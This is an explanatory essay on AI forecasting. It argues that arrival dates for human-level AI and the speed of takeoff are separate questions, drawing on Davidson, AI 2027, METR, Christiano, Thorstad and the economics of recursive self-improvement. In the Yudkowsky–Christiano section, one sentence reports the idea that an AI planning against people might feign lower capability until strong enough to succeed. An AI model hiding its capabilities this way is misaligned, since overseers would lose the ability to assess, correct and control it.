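The model contains both of the links described above. Davidson found that shortening takeoff by two years, with the difficulty of human-level AI unchanged, delayed human-level AI by about three years. But he also expected a faster takeoff if human-level AI was easier to build, because an easier goal leaves less room for a large gap before it. The table gives his probabilities, which he described as unstable, for two estimates of the computing needed.

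| Time from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks | If training takes 10^36 operations | If training takes 10^31 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Less than 10 years | 80% | 90% |

The second column describes a world in which AI is 100,000 times cheaper to train and arrives much sooner. The probabilities rise by only 10 to 20 percentage points, so Davidson treated an early date as evidence of a fast takeoff, but not strong evidence.

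The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo ran the model with his own assumptions. He lowered the training requirement to 3 × 10^29 operations and then cut the gap from four factors of ten to two, reasoning that a smaller requirement probably means a smaller gap. He also doubled the returns to software research. With these inputs, the model predicted a singularity in mid-2028. Because he had built the shared cause into his inputs, the result is not independent evidence for it.

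In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander found that most changes to the model's settings changed the arrival date but not the shape of the curve. He trusted the date less than the takeoff speed because he suspected that forecasters adjust their many inputs until the answer matches prevailing opinion, which at the time favoured the 2030s or early 2040s. There was no prevailing opinion about takeoff speed. The model also assumes that capability rises smoothly with effective compute. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought that somebody might find a method far better than deep learning, and the calculation would then no longer apply.

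### Models since 2025

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, put its main milestones within months of one another in 2027, including AI that outperforms human programmers, AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and superintelligence. They were so close together because automated AI research shortened every later step. The scenario was both soon and sudden, like Ann's forecast, but *AI 2027* presented it with large uncertainty.

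In December 2025 the same forecasting group replaced its earlier models with a single model of both arrival dates and takeoff. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier models did. Much of the delay comes from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. This is an example of the fixed-difficulty link. In the example above, if the second half of the research ran at one and a half times today's pace instead of double, easy AI would take 8.3 years to arrive instead of 7.5.

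A model can also predict an arrival date while giving almost no information about takeoff. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, does not separate software engineering from *research taste*, the judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The paper therefore presents its result as a forecast of arrival, not of takeoff. The AI Futures model has a second phase, in which superhuman research taste speeds up progress after coding has been automated. METR notes that takeoff could be faster than the simple model implies if better taste makes AI development many times more efficient.

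## Do the failed dates refute a fast takeoff?

The failed dates do not refute a fast takeoff, because they did not come from the argument for one. Forecasters mostly based them on hardware trends, and Yudkowsky also relied on confidence in his own design. The misses refute some of those beliefs and are a reason to trust some of the forecasters less, but they are very weak evidence about how long a takeoff would last.

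### Who argued from the dates

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *The Maes-Garreau Point* that forecasters tend to place the singularity within their own lifetimes. He got the idea from Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who gave a talk in 1993 about people who hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into computers. She had compared the year each of them expected this to be possible with the year they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched every time. Maes did not keep the data, so fourteen years later Kelly collected singularity forecasts himself. In about half of them, the singularity came before the forecaster's death, assuming everyone lives to 100.

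That is much weaker than the pattern Maes reported. A forty-year-old who will live to 100 has sixty years to see the singularity, yet half of the forecasts fell outside the forecaster's lifetime. If people put AI near the end of their own lives, older people should expect much shorter waits than younger ones. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted waiting time, which is practically zero, and concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI. Guesses about motive can also go either way. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten once suspected that the wish to live to see AI made forecasts too early, but came to think that Open Philanthropy's forecast was biased in the opposite direction.

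Kelly's list gave 2005 as Yudkowsky's date. In an online discussion in 2010, one reader doubted that Yudkowsky had ever predicted it, and another found an old statement in which he gave a range of 2005 to 2020. He had started from his real guess, 2008 to 2015, and widened it until an arrival outside it seemed unlikely. That statement suggests Kelly took the earliest year of the range as the forecast. But the discussion also included a passage in which Yudkowsky called 2005 a "target date" that he thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting if somebody gave him a hundred million dollars a year. The choice of year makes little difference to Kelly's law, since Yudkowsky would turn 26 in 2005 and 41 in 2020. Neither year fits Maes's version, in which the rescue comes just in time.

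Kelly did not dispute the speed of the takeoff. He reported that the believers all expected the first superhuman AI to immediately work out how to copy a human mind, and their hopes depended on this. Someone who expected a thirty-year takeoff would have to live through those thirty years too. The wish to be rescued could therefore bias a forecast of speed as easily as a forecast of arrival, but Kelly applied his law only to dates.

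Lists of failed predictions come closer to the mistaken inference. *Vernor Vinge*, an entry in an online archive of AI forecasts, marks Vinge's 1993 prediction as incorrect because thirty years passed without superhuman intelligence "and without the end of the human era". The entry ignores the window Vinge gave in the same essay, which runs to 2030. It also counts two failures where there is at most one. Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after superhuman intelligence became possible, so the second claim can't be tested until then. The archive's entry for Yudkowsky similarly quotes the four-year sum, in a passage that gives no calendar year, and marks it wrong because computing speed had not shown runaway growth by 2021.

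Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other smart people who have thought about the subject for a long time. He listed the failed predictions, including transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and a seed AI built by the Institute's small team, as "fairly clearcut" evidence. He listed the sudden takeoff as "somewhat disputable", since nobody yet knows it to be wrong.

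Garfinkel criticised the takeoff claim on its merits. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had pointed out that a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel replied that even if ten million lines of code were enough for a human-level system, computing power could still be the main obstacle to building one. His doubts did not begin with the failed dates. Two years earlier, he had already discussed the "brain in a box" idea and the implications of smooth progress in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

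### The inference in numbers

Suppose a reader in 2000 thinks that hard and gradual takeoffs are equally likely. Let *a* be the chance of human-level AI by 2010 if the takeoff will be hard, and *b* the chance if it will be gradual. When 2010 ends without human-level AI, the reader's probability of a hard takeoff becomes

(1 − a) ÷ [(1 − a) + (1 − b)].

If *a* and *b* are equal, the answer is 50 per cent, whatever their size. Even if both camps had been 90 per cent sure of AI by 2010, its absence would count equally against both. If *a* is 50 per cent and *b* is 20 per cent, the answer is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.8), so the miss lowers an undecided reader's belief in a hard takeoff from 50 per cent to about 38 per cent.

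The odds given by believers in a hard takeoff can be used for *a* only if those odds came from the takeoff theory. Spike Jones expected a hard takeoff in about fifty years, so he could believe the theory without expecting AI by 2010. The next table splits the reader's belief in a hard takeoff equally between a version like Yudkowsky's and a version like Jones's. Together, the two versions still give a 50 per cent chance of AI by 2010.

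| View | Reader's probability in 2000 | Chance of AI by 2010 on this view | Reader's probability after 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and sudden | 25% | 90% | 4% |
| Late and sudden | 25% | 10% | 35% |
| Gradual | 50% | 20% | 62% |

The reader's probability for a takeoff that is both soon and sudden falls from 25 to 4 per cent. But a late and sudden takeoff becomes more likely, so the total for a sudden takeoff falls only to 38 per cent. Somebody who treats "soon and sudden" as a single theory mistakenly applies the first fall to sudden takeoffs in general.

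The failed dates could even be evidence for a hard takeoff. *Why early singularities are softer* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) argues that an early singularity is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one. On that view, *a* is smaller than *b*. With the two figures swapped, so that *a* is 20 per cent and *b* is 50, the failed dates raise the probability of a hard takeoff from 50 to about 62 per cent.

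### What the misses do refute

The failed dates most clearly undermine the idea that human-level AI arrives when hardware matches the brain. Yudkowsky (2021) made this case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a set of imagined conversations with earlier forecasters. In his account, Moravec estimated in *Mind Children* (1988) that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second, and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

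Yudkowsky argued that the arrival date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
- how quickly people learn about cognition and algorithms
- how much computing power an AI needs at each level of that knowledge.

Forecasters can graph only the first. The power needed falls as knowledge grows, while the power available rises, so the two lines should cross eventually, but nobody can calculate when without the other two quantities. He included his own 1999 estimate that a seed AI would take off in 2020 and that nanotechnological war would come before 2015.

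He also rejected the Biological Anchors forecast, which gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2052. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he expected AI earlier than that and had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. This is in tension with his claim that the date is nearly impossible to forecast.

Others thought Yudkowsky had gone too far. In the discussion beneath his essay, Carl Shulman replied that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour applied to AI had grown by only a few. He concluded that hardware deserved the most attention in a forecast, alongside labour and time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec, who predicted in his book that a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would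 have it by 2030. Christiano thought Moravec expected transformative AI between those years. On that reading, Moravec's forecast has not failed yet. The misses therefore refute the simple rule that AI arrives as soon as one expensive machine has enough hardware, but not the view that cheap computing brings AI closer.

The misses also count against the belief that a small team had a workable design around 2001. Garfinkel quotes the Institute's claim that Flare, a programming language it planned to use for a seed AI, would solve problems that no other language realistically could. As late as 2005, Yudkowsky thought his newest theory might let a handful of brilliant people build the AI. His defenders could say that nobody tested the plan because the money never came, and an unfunded project would have missed 2008 anyway. The lack of any later use is better evidence against the designs than the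 missed date. Garfinkel knew of no promising later work that built on the designs, though he had only skimmed some of the designs.

Third, the failed dates discredit the narrow range of Yudkowsky's forecast. He meant 2005 to 2020 to include every date that seemed reasonably likely, and that whole period has passed. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 forecasts of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another and that their forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier failed ones. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years away. Given that record, nobody in 2002 had grounds for a range as narrow as fifteen years. Yudkowsky points out that almost nobody was attaching probabilities to such forecasts in 1999. He also warns against keeping the same bad method and the same middle date while widening the range to avoid embarrassment.

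Past hype is a reason to correct forecast arrival dates in particular. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied this history for Open Philanthropy, asked whether forecasters should adjust their views on the timing of human-level AI for patterns in earlier predictions. Correcting forecasts of takeoff speed in the same way would require a record of earlier takeoffs, and there are none.

### Trusting the forecaster

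The strongest objection concerns the forecasters' credibility. Few readers can fully judge the case for a fast takeoff themselves, so they rely partly on the people who make it. If those people were confidently wrong about dates, readers should give less weight to their confidence about speed. Garfinkel made this kind of argument against Yudkowsky, whom he accused of habitually stating dramatic views with too much confidence. Such a habit can affect a person's views on any subject.

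How much the missed dates should change a reader's estimate depends on how much the reader relied on the forecaster's opinion. Suppose that a reader would give a fast takeoff 20 per cent on the arguments alone, and the forecaster gives it 90. Weighting the two equally gives 55 per cent. After learning about the missed dates, the reader might cut the forecaster's weight from a half to a quarter, which gives 37.5 per cent. Ignoring the forecaster altogether gives 20. The missed dates can therefore remove the 35 points that came from trust, but they give no reason to go below 20 unless the reader also suspects that the forecaster presented the arguments unfairly. There is some reason to suspect this, since Garfinkel later said that early advocates had left many possible arguments for slower takeoffs unanswered.

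His sample is also biased, as he says. He chose examples because they were bad, thought a full survey would look better, and put the chance that he would have to correct something at about 50 per cent. A hand-picked list can show that some people make a certain kind of mistake, but not how often they make it.

One commenter on the post called a mixed record "the price of entry" for people who break new ground. He proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still taking his general outlook seriously. Garfinkel replied that being unusually original doesn't necessarily make someone's probability estimates unusually trustworthy. Both points support reading Yudkowsky's argument about takeoff speed because he is original, and then basing the probability on the argument itself.

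Yudkowsky wrote in the 2021 essay that the failure of earlier arguments may justify "defeasible skepticism, but not invincible skepticism" about a new one, and that an old failure stays relevant if the new argument repeats the mistake. By that test, his 1998 takeoff estimate of between one hour and one year does badly, because it depended on his confidence in his own design, which also produced his early dates. The argument about reinvested intelligence does not depend on that design, so the failed dates bear on it much less. Like the hardware forecasts, though, it needs a quantity that nobody had measured, in this case how fast the work gets harder.

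He has also asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel describes him as disavowing everything from before 2003. The later cut-off would cover the 2002 forecast of 2005 to 2020 as well as the 2008 date. But either cut-off would also exclude *Staring into the Singularity* and *Singularity Analysis*, which contain the earliest arguments for a fast takeoff, so the case would rest on the 2008 debate and later work. Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky's accounts of his early mistakes are mostly about underestimating the danger of AI, and that none Garfinkel had seen dealt with the failed forecasts.

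### Can anything count against a fast takeoff?

If missed dates hardly count against a fast takeoff, a critic may suspect that nothing could, since forecasters can always move the date and keep the rest of the forecast. *Futurist Thought and Singularity*, a personal web page, estimated around 1998 that the technology for a singularity would exist between late 2010 and late 2014. In December 2010 the page stood by the estimate, while noting that people tend to push their predictions further into the future. In 2020 it acknowledged that the singularity had not happened and attributed this to slow progress in automatic programming. By December 2022, after the success of large language models, it said the singularity might be "really, really close". These remarks revise the date without mentioning the speed of takeoff.

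A claim can be falsifiable even if nobody can test it yet. Ann's forecast fails if human-level AI arrives and superintelligence does not follow by the fifth day. More generally, if machines could do all the work of AI researchers and were still near human level five years later, the hard takeoff forecast would be wrong. This test would be decisive, but researchers could run it only after such machines existed, which would be too late to help anyone prepare.

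Some versions of the thesis also imply predictions about the years before takeoff. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky described the scenario he tended to imagine as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with little computing power finds a few deep insights and writes an AI that can reprogram itself. Garfinkel observed that AI progress over the following decade had depended on huge amounts of computing and data, and thought that Yudkowsky's prediction would probably fail. That dependence is evidence against the basement version, and it would be just as strong if nobody had forecast a date. It is weaker evidence against a fast takeoff that starts in a large laboratory with a lot of hardware.

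The other kind of early evidence is a measurement of how much harder each improvement is than the last, which people on the mailing lists had few ways to get. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called for research on this question and quoted a 2010 review by Anders Sandberg, who found a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Without a model, advocates could not say which observations would lower their confidence, so the charge of unfalsifiability was stronger against the early lists than it is now.

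### Attacking the growth itself

A critic can dispute a fast takeoff without mentioning any date. *The Curve of Capability* does so with an example from its author's home computers. In the late 1980s the author added half a megabyte of memory to an Amiga, and years later added 2,048 megabytes to a Dell. The second upgrade was about four thousand times larger but helped about as much, because each doubled the computer's memory. If every doubling of resources adds the same amount of capability, a self-improving AI has to keep doubling its resources to improve at a steady rate. Yudkowsky cites the human brain as evidence against this view, since a threefold increase in its size seems to have achieved a great deal.

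The fullest critique of this kind is *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2022). Thorstad observed that critics usually either question the idea of general intelligence or deny that machines will reach human level soon. He accepted both the idea and the forecast for the sake of argument, and questioned the growth that advocates expect afterwards. His argument therefore does not depend on when human-level AI arrives.

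One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In computer chips, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept up Moore's law only by spending far more on research. He thinks AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject rather than the researcher.

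His chip figure can be used in Yudkowsky's sum. At two years each, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. For the work per doubling to rise eighteenfold, each doubling must have needed about 14 per cent more research than the one before. That makes *g* 1.14 and *r* 0.57. Diminishing returns of this size would barely slow the takeoff, since ten doublings would take 4.7 years instead of just under 4.

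Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is a stronger objection. If one-tenth of a process cannot speed up, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Chip research might have a fixed tenth like this, such as the time it takes to build factories. The table shows the sum with both of his points applied and the first doubling kept at two years.

| Assumptions | Time for ten doublings |
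|---|---|
| Each doubling needs the same work, and all of it speeds up | Just under 4 years |
| Each doubling needs 14% more work, and all of it speeds up | 4.7 years |
| Each doubling needs the same work, but a tenth cannot speed up | 5.6 years |
| Each doubling needs 14% more work, and a tenth cannot speed up | 8.1 years |

In the last row the sixth doubling is the shortest, at about six months, and each later one takes longer. Growth speeds up for a few years and then slows, so it never runs away. But ten doublings take only about four times as long as the first. If the first took a week, as it might for an AI rewriting its own software, and the same proportions held, all ten would take about a month. The case for a hard takeoff therefore depends more on the length of the first doubling than on the 14 per cent.

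Thorstad also doubts that ten doublings of computing power would produce anything like superintelligence. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in tasks such as weather prediction. Transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but he thinks it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This objection applies to any takeoff forecast that measures progress by speed alone, so an advocate has to show that faster research also brings better ideas.

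In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from empirical evidence that feedback loops in software could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. They and Thorstad disagree about how quickly returns diminish and how much automation can make up for it. Researchers can investigate both questions without knowing when human-level AI will arrive.

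## Does gradual progress refute an early date, or early progress prove a fast takeoff?

Neither inference is sound. Steady progress can lead to human-level AI within a few years if it is fast enough, and AI that reaches that level earlier than most people expected may still improve slowly afterwards. The first mistake comes largely from the phrase "slow takeoff", which many people take to mean that AI is far away.

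### "Slow" heard as "late"

Takeoff speed describes how quickly takeoff happens, regardless of when it begins. A plane that leaves on Friday is faster than a car that leaves on Monday, even if the car arrives first. For years, some people who work on AI safety took "fast takeoff" to mean that takeoff would happen soon, an easy mistake because "fast" often means "soon" in ordinary speech.

Critics of the terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff have proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Defenders reply that people who confuse arrival date with takeoff speed will keep doing so under the new names. "Smooth" also suggests that everybody would have time to adjust, but even a smooth takeoff can be short. Any pair of words leaves the boundary between them vague, so it is clearer to state where the takeoff starts, where it ends and how many months it lasts.

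Davidson also thinks "slow takeoff" is a misnomer, although his model describes what many people mean by it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares his forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave only about a 10 per cent chance that takeoff would last under three months, counting from when AI can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks.

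### Christiano's gradualism

Christiano is the best-known defender of a slow takeoff. He also expected AI later than Yudkowsky did, which made the two views easy to confuse. His prediction, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows 2.8 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years. A four-year doubling needs growth of 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100 per cent. The prediction doesn't specify when the four years begin, so they could start in 2027 or 2077.

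Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, and he and Yudkowsky argued over the question in 2021. His main reason for expecting a gradual one was that before anyone can build a machine that transforms the world, somebody will be able to build a slightly worse one that is still very useful. He pointed to chess programs, which improved along a predictable curve, and to British economic output, which grew smoothly through the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky pointed to the first nuclear bomb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which had no slightly worse predecessors that did most of the job.

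Yudkowsky allowed that progress might look smooth in hindsight to someone who knew what to measure. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about it, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The growth rate is constant, but people who watched only the effects would see almost nothing for years and then a sudden, large change.

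He also gave two reasons why economic statistics might not give advance warning. Governments can take years to approve a technology such as the self-driving car, so useful AI might exist without adding much to economic output. And an AI that planned to act against people might pretend to be less capable until it was strong enough to succeed.

Much of the argument was about chimpanzees and humans, whose brains differ in size by a factor of about four but whose achievements differ by far more. Astral Codex Ten uses the example to estimate how long a takeoff might last. The step from the chimpanzee level to humans took about seven million years, or 1.4 per cent of the roughly 500 million years that animals have been evolving since the Cambrian period. The same share of the history of AI since 1955 is about one year. The blog calls this comparison "very very unlikely and forced". At most, the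 comparison shows that the evolutionary record does not rule out a short takeoff.

Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could bring large gains in those abilities. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department and then opens one. AI companies are already trying to make their systems useful, so fewer such gains should remain. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had not selected humans for building nuclear reactors either. It selected them for chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting abilities were general enough to build reactors. But he accepted that progress should look at least somewhat different when engineers are aiming for generality.

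Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Progress would then start speeding up earlier and do so over a longer period, so for a given difficulty, a gradual approach reaches human level sooner.

An early arrival can count against Christiano's prediction only if the economy has stayed ordinary until then. Suppose that world output grows at its usual 2.8 per cent in 2025 and 2026 and then doubles during 2029. For a four-year doubling to finish first, output would have to grow by about 38 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. If it did not, the takeoff would be fast by his standard. The evidence against him would be the lack of faster growth beforehand, so a one-year doubling in 2079 after decades of ordinary growth would refute him just as well.

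### When AI comes sooner than expected

The opposite mistake is to treat early progress as proof of a hard takeoff. Forecasters have had surprises. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which two of the project's forecasters, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving. They defined AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

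| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's date moved 29 years earlier in about four years. One reason he gave was that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. The test results showed he had been wrong about how quickly AI would improve up to that point, but they didn't measure how quickly an AI would improve once it could do its own research.

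Whether an early arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely depends on why AI came early. If the algorithms were easy to find, an AI doing research might also find the next ones easily, so an early date and a fast takeoff can have a common cause. If AI came early only because companies spent more than expected on computers, the link is weaker, because an AI that rewrites its own software does not get more chips by doing so.

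Larger training runs and better algorithms have both contributed to AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. On those figures, larger training runs account for more than half of the growth in effective compute, which combines the two. Other estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, so the split is uncertain.

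Commercial success before human-level AI is, if anything, mild evidence for a gradual takeoff. Suppose a believer in a sudden takeoff expects yearly AI revenue just before it to be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six factors of ten equally likely. By April 2026 Anthropic alone had annualised revenue in the $10 billion range, three factors of ten above the minimum, so the believer had given only a 50 per cent chance that revenue would get this far. A gradualist would have been nearly certain of it. An undecided reader should then move from 50 to about 67 per cent in favour of a gradual takeoff.

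A believer in a sudden takeoff can refuse to set such a range. If the takeoff depends on a kind of AI that nobody has built, a theory about it need not predict what today's products earn, just as the law of conservation of energy does not predict how fast a radioactive element decays. Revenue would then not be evidence either way. But the believer still has to hold that today's kind of AI will level off before it transforms the economy, because otherwise a gradual takeoff would come before the sudden one. Each further tenfold increase in revenue makes that position harder to maintain.

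### Early AGI without much of a takeoff

Many people now expect AGI soon and are not especially worried about it. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report, tried to explain this in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She recalls that a decade earlier, disagreements about the danger of AI were mostly about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Now even relative sceptics often expect it within five or ten years. She suspects that they expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to change the physical world.

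Cotra compares views of takeoff by holding the date fixed. She asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She then asks how many years' worth of progress at the old human pace those fields would make in each calendar year.

- On a *fast* view, AI first improves its own software for some months while physical technology barely changes. It then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days.
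- On a *slow* view, AI has to automate the factories that make its hardware as well, so progress builds up more gradually. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years.
- On what she takes to be the *sceptical* view, research goes modestly faster, or AI merely keeps it from slowing down, and there is no takeoff.

A sceptic of this kind and a believer in the fast view can agree on an arrival date of 2028 and disagree about almost everything that follows. Cotra gives the example of a country with a six-month lead in AI. That country could probably impose its will on everyone else if six months of AI research is worth centuries of weapons research, but probably not if those six months are worth only a year or two.

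She adds that some of the disagreement comes from diluted definitions of AGI. People who expect AGI within a year or two often use a weaker standard than others do, which makes the takeoff look longer. The next table gives one forecaster's dates for AGI under two definitions, with the same underlying beliefs.

| | Loose definition of AGI | Strict definition of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 2027 | 2031 |
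| Superintelligence arrives | 2032 | 2032 |
| Length of takeoff | 5 years | 1 year |

The loose definition makes the same forecast both earlier and more gradual. Someone who hears this forecaster predict "AGI in 2027" and expects superintelligence a year later has combined the date from one column with the speed from the other.

Some people hope for an early arrival and a gradual takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it, because safety researchers could by then experiment on very powerful systems. The argument treats arrival date and takeoff speed as separate quantities that people might trade against each other. It fails if extra years before arrival would be worth more than extra years during a slow takeoff.

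### Evidence about the date

METR measures an AI's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland responded to METR's revised measurements and several new models by lowering their estimates of how long the horizon takes to double. Both had estimated 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland 4.5.

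A steady trend like this can lead to an early date. A task horizon of one hour must double eleven times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That takes 44 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about five years if it doubles every 5.5 months.

Forecasting from the trend requires deciding how long a horizon is enough. The group uses the trend to date the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at an 80 per cent success rate. That removed about 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or six months at his new rate. It matters more whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. METR objects that changing the group's parameter for this could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

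The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into a single score. In August 2026, AI Futures Project put the best models' score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Like the time horizon, the index helps date a milestone only if researchers know which score corresponds to it. A change in its slope could be evidence about takeoff speed, but only once researchers had separated the effect of AI doing research from that of larger budgets.

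### Evidence about the speed

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback itself. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI progress would keep speeding up even when companies added no researchers and no computers. In terms of Yudkowsky's sum, each doubling would then take less time than the one before. Their condition, in its simplest form, is

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

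They estimate the first term by comparing growth in results with growth in effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The last term comes from Epoch's index, which rises by roughly 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency is multiplied by about 2.7. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

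They had almost no direct data on that term, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. A twofold gain would give about 4 per cent a point, and reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of about ninefold.

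But the return seems to be rising. Kokotajlo estimates that AI coding tools now give a twofold speed-up, and he thinks the excess over 1 doubles every five months, or about every 6 points on the index. On those figures, the return is now about 6 per cent a point and would approach 12 as the speed-up grew, which is still below the threshold. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that the excess doubles every 3.5 months, in which case the return would approach 17 and eventually cross the threshold. Whether the estimate ever crosses it therefore depends on a six-week difference in one doubling time. This calculation is a crude combination of two models, and it overstates the return because coding is only part of research.

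Crossing this threshold would not establish a hard takeoff, because doublings that get only slightly shorter each time can still add up to many years. The acceleration could also be temporary. AI might quickly improve the parts of training where results are easy to check, such as how efficiently a program runs, and then be limited by slower progress on the rest. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast by using the chip more fully. AI could also get much better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at other work, which would accelerate software but not the economy.

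Cunningham and colleagues list several forecasts as evidence for an acceleration, but not all of them are about speed. An August 2025 survey did ask about speed, and the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, instead forecast a date, giving a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to build its own successor unaided. Such an AI could do all the research and still need as long for each generation as people did. Cunningham and colleagues' own definitions distinguish an AI that can do the research from one whose progress sustains itself.

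### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* forecasters estimate when the automated coder will arrive separately from how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. The two estimates can move in opposite directions. In January 2026, Lifland expected the automated coder about a year and a half later than his group's model predicted, but AI at the level of top experts about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because the model left out automated chip research and the automation of the wider economy. His adjustments shortened the gap between the two milestones by roughly three years.

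In April the group moved its dates earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected the automated coder earlier than Lifland did but expert-level AI later, which implies a slower takeoff from an earlier start.

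The August revision also moved the dates slightly earlier for the model as a whole. It made the takeoff somewhat slower because the group added a step it had left out. A company that finds a better algorithm has to train a new model before it benefits, so a round of improvement cannot be shorter than the training run. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, also adjusted the model's results by hand. In a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months for the step from automated coder to expert-level AI, to allow for delays the model might have missed. In many others he set a maximum of two, five or ten years, because the model leaves out AI that helps to make chips.

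By then the group had three ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding speed-up and company revenue, and was surprised that they gave similar answers. All three extrapolate trends from before the automated coder exists, so their agreement is evidence about its arrival date but not about the takeoff that follows. Since August the forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so they do not predict what will happen under regulation.

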